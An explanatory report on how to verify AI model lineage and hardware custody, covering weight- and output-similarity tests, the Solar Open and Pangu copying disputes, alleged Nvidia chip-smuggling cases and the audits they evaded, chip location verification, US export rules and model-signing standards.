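Wu and colleagues measured how much similarity shared training data can cause. They gave 32 models the same 250 unfinished sentences and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens, mainly using a layer close to the output. They scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two models that share 13 of their 20 tokens score 13/27, or 0.48.

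| Relationship between the two models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent training on identical data | 0.48 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The independently trained models were more alike than the models that shared weights. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in models that other organisations had trained on the same dataset, so it does not seem peculiar to Pythia, which supplied the identical-data pairs. Copied weights and shared training data can both produce a high score, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

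Fine-tuning changed the score by very different amounts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against Alibaba's own chat version of it. DeepSeek built several smaller models by training published Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The five tested scored between 0.26 and 0.57 against the models they started from. In all five cases, the true parent was among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it ranked first in only one. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to narrow down a list of suspects before running other tests.

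### The Solar Open 100B dispute

A public accusation in South Korea showed that a test comparing weights can go badly wrong if those weights did not start out random. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in the science ministry's programme, which required training from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, a smaller Korean AI company, claimed on GitHub that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, his main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

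LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers passing through a model within a manageable range. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning they match exactly. Most of a model's weights start as random positive and negative numbers, but developers normally start every LayerNorm weight at 1. Training adjusts these weights, but most stay positive. The LayerNorm weights of two independent models therefore point in roughly the same direction, whatever the models have learned.

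For example, suppose one model has the LayerNorm weights (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) and another has (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.96 = 2.96. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 3.08, so the cosine similarity is 2.96 ÷ 3.08, or about 0.96.

Both lists have an average of 1. Subtracting that average leaves only what training changed: (0, −0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, −0.2). The products now add up to −0.04 and the squares in each list add up to 0.08, so the similarity is −0.5. Training moved the two sets of weights in largely opposite directions, even though they looked nearly identical by raw cosine similarity.

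Chance would also produce about the reported figure of 0.968 in longer lists. Two unrelated lists that each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 will have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Ko needed to show that 0.968 was unusual for independent models, and could have checked this simply with a comparison to a third, unrelated model.

Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints and called the LayerNorm result a statistical illusion. Upstage had also calculated Pearson correlations, which subtract the average as in the example above, and reported no sign of shared learning. A machine-learning researcher at Kakao, another Korean company, publicly agreed that Solar Open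 was not derived from the Chinese model.

Press accounts of the session differ on what the figure of 0.0004 per cent means. KoreaTechDesk wrote that only 0.0004 per cent of Solar Open's parameters "matched" those of the Chinese model. According to Digital Today, 0.0004 per cent was the share of the model that the disputed layers make up, which is about 400,000 of its 100 billion weights. Digital Today reports that Kim concluded from this that the other 99.9996 per cent was different, but establishing that would require comparing the other weights.

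Kim also compared the tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The two share about 80,000 entries, which is 41 per cent of Solar Open's 196,000 and 53 per cent of the Chinese model's roughly 150,000. Both figures are below the 70 per cent that Kim said is typical of related tokenizers. But a tokenizer is separate from the weights, so a company can copy a model, replace its tokenizer and train the model to use the new one.

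The logs were better evidence because they bore directly on how training began. They showed an error that started high and gradually fell. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens its starting error should be about 12.2, the natural logarithm of 196,000. A copied model with its original tokenizer would start far lower. But a copied model with a new tokenizer might also start high, and an audience cannot tell from a chart whether the log behind it is genuine. Re-running the first segment from the saved starting weights would have tested both points.

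Ko revised his analysis after the criticism. KoreaTechDesk reported on 3 January that the science ministry would carry out a further check before its mid-January evaluation. Upstage remained in the programme, so the ministry evidently did not accept that the model was a copy.

### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

Subtracting the average does not fix the statistic used in an earlier dispute. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qiu and colleagues cite the resulting paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, among reports that raised questions about supposedly independent models.

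The method uses standard deviation to measure how widely the attention weights in each layer are spread. This reduces billions of weights to a few short lists, with one number per layer. The group then calculated how closely two models' lists rise and fall together, and reported a correlation of 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied training the model on top of another company's and said it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Critics of the method pointed out that it also gave high correlations for models with no known connection.

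This is a serious objection, because the spread of the weights may follow a similar pattern from the first layer to the last in many models. Any two lists with the same general trend will be strongly correlated. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 4) have a correlation of 0.91, although they share only a rising trend. A model also has only a few dozen layers to compare, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, which makes the comparison even less informative. To interpret 0.927, a checker would need the scores of many independent pairs with similar designs. If some of those pairs reach 0.9, then 0.927 is weak evidence of copying.

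The method's one advantage is that it is not affected by a simple disguise, rearranging the units inside a layer, because this does not change the spread of the layer's weights. But it discards nearly all the detail that would distinguish a copy from an independent model.

The dispute appears unresolved. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on it, and no one seems to have published an independent examination of Pangu's training records. Alibaba may be able to settle the question without Huawei's help. Huawei released Pangu's weights, so Alibaba could run the training-order test if it kept the order of Qwen's training data. Zhipu AI could do the same with Solar Open.

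### What a result says about a record

Suppose an auditor compares the invented company's model with a published one and finds that most of the large blocks of weights are highly correlated. According to the company's log, training started from random weights, so either the log is false or the published model came from the company's. The similarity doesn't show which model came from the other, so the auditor needs dates, such as timestamps or the published model's release date, to tell which existed first. The auditor should also consider whether both were built from a third model.

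The training-order test does indicate which model was derived from the other, because the random order of the training data is specific to one run. If the company's model shows traces of the order in which the other developer used its training data, the company probably started from that developer's weights.

A match in outputs alone is weaker evidence against the record, because distillation or shared web text could also explain it. The auditor should ask for the training data, and for the first checkpoint if the company kept it. If that checkpoint already resembles the published model, shared data is an unlikely explanation.

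A failure to match is much weaker evidence than a match. The developer of one of the Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested described it as a fine-tuned version of Pythia, yet its p-value was 0.64, which an independent model might also get. Before relying on a negative result, an auditor should run the same test on known copies of similar size that have had as much further training, to see how many it detects.

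The result also applies only to the models the auditor compared. If the company started from a private model it bought or received through a leak, no comparison with published models would reveal this. In that case, the company's own records of the first steps of training are still the best evidence of where its weights came from.

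## Following chips and servers from seller to data centre

Chips are easier to trace than weights because a chip is a physical object with its own serial number and cannot be in two places at once. Ideally, an unbroken series of records, called a chain of custody, shows who held the chip at each moment. The chain usually begins with the chip's maker, such as Nvidia. A server builder, such as Dell or Super Micro, then installs the chip in a server, which often passes through a distributor before it reaches the buyer and the data centre where it will run.

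### The record at each link

Suppose the invented company's cloud provider bought its 4,000 H100s in 500 eight-chip servers. Every party in the supply chain should have records of those servers.

| Link | Main records | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip serial numbers, dispatch lists, the public key for each chip | The maker sold these chips to this server builder | Where the chips went next |
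| Server builder | Build record of the chips in each server, invoice, the buyer's end-user statement | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | Whether the buyer told the truth about who would use it |
| Distributor | Purchase and resale invoices, warehouse records, export papers | The distributor received goods and passed them on | Whether the boxes held what the papers describe |
| Buyer | Receiving report, list of assets, loan or lease papers | The buyer accepted delivery | Whether the buyer still has the servers |
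| Data centre | Lease, power contract, monitoring logs | The site can run the servers, and machines are running there | Who owns the servers and who uses them remotely |

The build record is especially useful because it links the number on the outside of a server to the numbers of the eight chips inside. An inspector who reads only the outside number can't confirm which chips the server contains.

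Each handover should also produce two records, one from each side. If the distributor's dispatch list has 500 serial numbers and the provider's receiving report has 480, somebody has to explain the other 20. This comparison fails if the two sides collude.

Shipping papers and labels are weak evidence on their own. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, admitted smuggling Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong with false shipping documents, one of which described the chips as "Computer Servers". Checking the buyer would have worked better, because Hsu's company had been inactive for almost ten years before it started buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with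 those of a made-up company called SANDKYAN.

Sellers sometimes catch a bad order before anything ships. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports prosecutors' allegations that three men tried to buy 232 servers for about $61.8 million through a company in Thailand, intending to send them to China. In January 2024 the server builder objected that the email thread included a company based in China but not the Thai company supposedly placing the order. Nvidia's staff were also suspicious, so the builder put the order on hold and refunded the part payment. Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks working. In the Super Micro case below, prosecutors allege that people inside the company got similar holds lifted.

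### Title, lease, lien and possession

Most of these records show who had the servers, which may not be who owned them. For example, a finance company could buy the provider's 500 servers and lease them to the provider. The finance company would have title, the provider would have possession, and the invented company, which rents computing time, would have neither.

A lender may also have a lien, a claim that lets it take and sell the property securing a debt if the borrower does not pay. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as security, and other cloud companies have since taken out similar loans. At the price in the Thai order, about $266,000 per server, the provider's 500 servers would be worth $133 million.

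In the United States, a lender normally makes its lien public by filing a short notice with the state where the borrower is registered. The notice names the borrower and lender and describes the property. Anyone can search for it under the borrower's name. When two lenders claim the same property, the one that filed first usually gets paid first.

The notice shows only that a lender has claimed, or expects to claim, an interest in the borrower's property, and when the lender filed it. A lender can file before lending any money, and can describe the property as broadly as "all assets", with no serial numbers or locations. The state does not check that the borrower owns the chips or that they exist.

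A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. A lender that financed the purchase of the servers can generally file up to 20 days after the borrower receives them and still take priority over earlier lenders, so a search on delivery day could miss the loan. A true lease doesn't require a filing, though companies that lease out equipment often file a notice as a precaution. Singapore and Malaysia have their own registers of charges against companies, with different rules, so a checker has to know where the borrower is registered as well as where the chips are.

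A careful lender would get the serial numbers from the server builder, write them into the loan contract and ask the finance company, if there is one, to confirm who has title. The lender would still need to check that the servers were in the data centre. Its inspection reports could be useful to a regulator, because the lender stands to lose money if the chips are missing and so has a reason to check carefully.

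### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

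Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Chang remains at large. Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement 12 November 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported the plea while Liaw's trial was still set for 2 November, so Sun probably entered it in October.

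Sun's plea does not prove that anyone else is guilty, and the account below remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive has argued that the people involved deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

Prosecutors say that the defendants and executives at Company-1 prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. They say Super Micro's Taiwan facilities then sent the servers to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Super Micro might have discovered this by requesting dispatch records directly from the logistics company. A simpler check would have been to test over the internet whether the servers responded from the data centre where they were supposed to be working.

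As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The best way to test such a claim is to check whether the leased space has enough power. In a Taiwanese case described below, about 50 servers were worth $21 million, or $420,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 6,000 servers. If each had eight chips and each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, as in the earlier energy example, running them all would take about 67 megawatts. Few sites have that much power to spare, and an auditor could have asked the landlord and the electricity company to confirm that it was available.

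In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1 to control access. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The auditors could have detected replicas, which a count can miss, by plugging in a server and asking its chips to sign a random number, as in hardware attestation. Only a working chip can pass this test, and the auditors would have had to choose the servers themselves. If every server on display was a replica, the first test would have exposed them. If only a tenth were replicas, testing 29 servers chosen at random would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, by the same sampling formula used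 for training segments.

The count is also only about a third of the 6,000 servers that $2.5 billion would buy at $420,000 each, and cheaper servers would make the gap wider. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the audit covering only some of the sites or purchases. But an auditor will notice missing servers only by checking the warehouse against the seller's list of everything the buyer has received, not by just counting what is there.

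The US Department of Commerce scheduled its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors allege that the day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on replicas and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, a claim inspectors could have checked by calling the firm.

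Checking the stickers against the maker's list would probably not have helped. If the stickers carried the numbers of real servers that Company-1 had bought, every number would have matched. The inspectors needed to read the numbers stored electronically in each server's chips, which a replica with no working chips would not have, and use the build record to check them against the number on the server.

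### Serial numbers in Shanghai

Serial numbers can be much better evidence when a server turns up somewhere unexpected. Business Today reports on a Bloomberg investigation into 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips. Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia partner, bought them from Dell. Bloomberg reported, citing documents submitted to Chinese authorities, that the servers ended up with Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. It verified their serial numbers with a source familiar with Dell's sale.

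The match is strong evidence that Dell sold these particular servers to Aperia and that a company in Shanghai later claimed to have them, and it required no information from anyone in between. It does not show who moved the servers, and Business Today reports that it is still unclear how they got to Shanghai. The date also matters because Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market and could sell it there until the United States restricted it in 2023.

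Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing. Singapore police arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers, and he has pleaded not guilty.

The Singapore case has since grown to five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, helped run two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. He faces one charge for each transaction. Prosecutors allege that both companies had grounds to suspect the servers were connected to crimes by Aperia. The charges concern fraud and the proceeds of crime, so prosecutors may not have to prove where the servers are now. Investigators have not found that any of the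 servers reached China.

To trace the 917 servers, a checker would want each one's serial number from the original supplier and every later invoice. An invoice for "20 servers" doesn't show which 20 Aperia sold, so a checker could easily lose track of individual machines over 41 transactions.

### The Megaspeed inventory

The founder of Shanghai Longteng also founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The company denies diverting any to China. Malaysia is investigating whether Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, re-exported chips it had imported for local data centres. The country's prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did.

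On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to take a full inventory of its AI chips and assess its compliance with US export rules. It said it had already cooperated with BIS inspections. Tom's Hardware notes that Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it has, which models they are, or what BIS had examined.

Megaspeed's own list of assets could be incomplete, so the law firm should start its inventory by asking Nvidia and the server builders for the serial numbers of everything they sold to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries, then account for every one. It should also get signed responses from the chips over a short period, so that nobody could move a server from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Since Megaspeed is paying for the work, outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the law firm published its method and the number of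 chips it couldn't find.

Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare the two figures to identify sites where they should ask about missing servers. If a site has imported 1,000 servers but uses only enough electricity for 300, the other 700 may be idle, in storage or somewhere else.

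### The Taiwan indictment

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. EconoTimes reports that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips allegedly entered China. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), the defendants include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, and allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports.

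IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls* describes an earlier stage of the investigation. The group allegedly falsified the end-user and customer-check documents, then kept the servers in a Taiwanese data centre for a while to make it look as if they had stayed there. The servers then allegedly went through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China.

If this is right, an inspector who visited the data centre at the right time would have found real, working servers with the correct serial numbers. Those servers would have passed every test that would have exposed Super Micro's alleged replicas. A single inspection proves possession only on that day, so catching this kind of diversion requires checking again later, preferably without warning.

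Taiwan has no law that specifically makes it a crime to export advanced AI chips to China, so prosecutors have relied on offences such as document forgery and breach of trust, which makes the false records central to the case. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. The company said that it sells mainly to established partners and provides no service, support or updates for diverted products. Its support records could help investigators, since a request about a particular serial number may reveal where a server has gone.

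### Asking a chip where it is

If chips reported their own location, frequent checks would cost much less than they do with inspectors. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of export checks described earlier, explains a method that checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

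Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including in Johor on a slow connection or in Shenzhen.

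A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Johor unless a different machine answers for it, which would require a stolen identity key. A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, and checkers would need landmark servers close to the places where chips are supposed to be.

The chip also takes time to compute its signature, and each millisecond of this that the checker can't account for adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. This matters most near a border. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a landmark in Taipei would need a reply within 2.5 milliseconds to rule Fuzhou out. The method would therefore be much less useful in the Taiwanese case than in Malaysia.

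A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply. Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, so a lack of replies would not have been suspicious by itself. A regulator could require owners to connect stored chips on certain dates, or send an inspector to any site whose chips stop responding. A chip's location also does not show who owns or uses it.

Even a chip confirmed to be in China may have been exported legally. BIS moved to case-by-case review of some chip exports to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and the US government has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai therefore has to look for a licence and check when the chip arrived.

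### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

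The bill allows site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Super Micro allegations suggest that sworn statements would add little, since people willing to forge a lease would probably also sign a false statement. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

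In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has also played down the need for tracking. Its chief executive said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and by October 2026 the company was saying that authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount.

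Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass. This version would require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory. An inventory system that relies on the owner's own count could repeat the problems of the August 2025 audit.

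Nvidia has moved towards tracking chips on its own initiative. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits.

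This should help with honest mistakes and with customers who divert only some of their chips, because a chip that disappears from the system will leave a gap. It wouldn't cover buyers who aren't neoclouds. Its reliability also depends on whether the reported location comes from a measured delay, which is hard to fake, or from software settings, which a customer might be able to change. Nvidia profits from the sales that these records are meant to check, so auditors should be able to test the data themselves.

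### The licence rule of November 2026

Location tracking cannot detect a Chinese company remotely using restricted chips abroad, because the chips stay where they should be. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

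BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to the Vanguard USA. The invented company's 4,000 chips are more than five times that amount, so its cloud provider would need to know whether it had a Chinese parent.

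The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

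The new records may be the most useful part of the rule for a checker. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that exporters are expected to obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive needs permission at that point, so checking the records from the delivery date is no longer enough.

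Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the transactions are reported every month. The reports must give the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of these details does not include serial numbers. BIS would therefore know that 500 servers went to a site in Malaysia, but if ten turned up in Shanghai, it would have to ask the seller whether they came from that shipment.

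The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on data centres finding out who their customers really are. A customer can hide its parent behind a shell company, much as Company-1 allegedly hid the buyers in China. Finding such a customer takes company registers, payment records and usage logs, because an inspection would show only that the correct number of chips were in place.

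## Proving who holds and who may transfer model weights

Delivering model weights only makes another copy, so the sender doesn't give them up as it would a server. A hash in the contract can confirm that the buyer received the right file, and the transfer log can show when. Neither record shows that the seller no longer has the weights. On a 10-gigabit connection, copying the invented company's file takes less than three minutes.

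Custody records for weights can therefore show that somebody had a copy at a certain time, but not that nobody else did. How much this matters depends on the kind of transfer.

### Four ways for weights to change hands

Suppose the invented company promises to delete its own copies after the sale in October. It can give the buyer a deletion log and a statement signed by a director, but the log covers only the copies that the deletion software found. Others may survive in backups, on an engineer's drive or with the cloud provider. A search for the sold file's hash would also miss the last checkpoint saved before training ended, which is nearly as good as the finished model but has a different hash.

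Encryption can make deletion easier to prove. If the seller encrypted every copy from the beginning and kept the only key in a security chip, destroying the key would make all the copies useless. The buyer would still have to trust that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy. Most buyers will have to rely on the contract, which can give them a right to inspect the seller's systems and set damages high enough to discourage cheating. If the seller later builds a new model from a copy it kept, a lineage test might also detect it.

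The chain of custody for open-weight models ends at publication, because the publisher can't track later copies. If a copy's hash matches that of the original, a checker can treat the two as identical without knowing who held the copy before. The checker still needs to establish who published the original and what the licence allows.

The owner's custody record can still look perfect after a thief copies the weights, because the original is still in place with the right hash. The best evidence is usually in the storage and network logs, which may show an unfamiliar account reading the whole file or an unusually large amount of data leaving the building. A thief who moved the data out slowly would be harder to spot. The invented company's file could be taken over 30 days at less than 7 gigabytes a day.

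When one company buys another, the weights may not move. If the buyer acquires the shares, the acquired company still owns the same files on the same machines, and only its owners change. If the buyer acquires the assets instead, the seller has to transfer its rights in the model by contract, even if nobody copies a file. An auditor who looked only for file transfers would miss both deals. The list of people who can open the weights is more informative, because it should change soon after either kind of purchase.

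### How model signing works

A signature can at least show who vouched for a file. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard way to sign a whole model, which usually consists of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. For the invented company, signing and checking would work like this:

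1. The company's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so that the model itself doesn't change.
4. If the company uses the public version of a service called Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log.
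5. The buyer checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

With Sigstore, which OpenSSF supports, the company doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. An employee logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to the employee's email address. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which dates it and lets the company look for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.

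Anyone can sign a model, so the buyer has to know whose signature to expect. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the checker to enter the claimed identity and the identity provider. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to look for a particular IBM email address on older models and for certain certificates from version 5.0 onward. If an impostor altered a Granite model and signed it with their own account, the signature would be valid, and only the identity check would expose the change.

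The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also recommends signing the model again at publication.

The Coalition, an industry group, overstates what signing does for owners. It argues that signing helps developers assert ownership because, if a developer signs every model it makes, nobody can pass off another model as its work. This protects the developer's name, but a thief could discard the signature file and sign the same weights as their own. The Coalition also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A court seems unlikely to agree, because a signature doesn't show that anyone trained or tested the model carefully.

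### Signed claims about training

A signed statement can also describe how the developer made the model. The Coalition distinguishes claims about a file's hash, about the process and inputs that produced the file, and about the file's properties, such as a test score. Each takes the form "as attested by identity A". If a claim proves false, the Coalition's remedy is for users to trust the signer less in future. Any fine or damages would have to come from a law or contract.

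*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a four-page proposal that reports no results yet, sorts its training record into six groups of claims.

| Group | What the signer claims | What a buyer can check | What rests on the signer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled them | The hash of any dataset the developer shares | That training used this data and no other |
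| Code | The training scripts, configuration and code versions | Whether the scripts match the code repository | That the machines ran these scripts |
| Software environment | The system image and main libraries | Whether those versions existed at the time | That the machines used them |
| Settings | The learning rate, batch size, random seeds and so on | Whether the values match the log | That both are true |
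| Computing | The type of chip and its software | Whether the chips match the cloud bill | That the developer used no other chips |
| The run | Start and end times, and hashes of the log and finished model | Whether the hashes match the files | That the times and the log's entries are true |

A buyer who has only the model and the signed record can confirm the signature and the finished model's hash. Almost every other check needs the data, the code, the log or someone else's records. The proposal would store some details, including the random seeds, only as hashes, so the buyer could not read them until the developer revealed the originals.

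Neither this record nor the paper's separate record for releases has a dedicated field for the starting weights or the owner. A developer could fill in all six groups for a fine-tuned model without clearly naming the model it came from. Anyone who adopts the scheme to establish provenance should add the hash of the starting weights, or the seed if training began from scratch.

The proposal's most practical idea is an automatic gate that screens each model before it enters a company's systems. Software checks the signatures and claims, scans the files for unsafe code, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. A model with too little evidence goes into quarantine. This would stop an employee from installing an unsigned model just because nobody had time to check it.

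Other proposals would link the signed statements together. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif describes a chain in which each stage, from training data to the model's output, has a signed statement that refers to the previous one. Like a hash chain, this would protect the statements from later changes but would not show that they were true.

### How widely developers use signing

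Several large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA signs each model version it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere have adopted signing. But IBM still calls the feature experimental. For 2026, OpenSSF planned to connect signing to more model-hosting websites, and it was still discussing how to represent a model's lineage.

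Signatures help only if someone checks them, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models still have to set up this check by hand. The Coalition's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a distributor altering a model is therefore true only for users who verify what they download.

Most public models come with much less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. Only 29.6 per cent named a base model, though some of the others may not have one, and only 7.1 per cent named a training dataset. These labels are also easy to falsify because the uploader writes them.

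Signing is far from universal even in ordinary programming, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6 per cent of 5.9 billion code changes, and only 0.02 per cent of those signatures were of the type that includes Sigstore's. Requiring signatures would probably help more than better tools alone. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and three older services, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and dedicated tools improved their quality.

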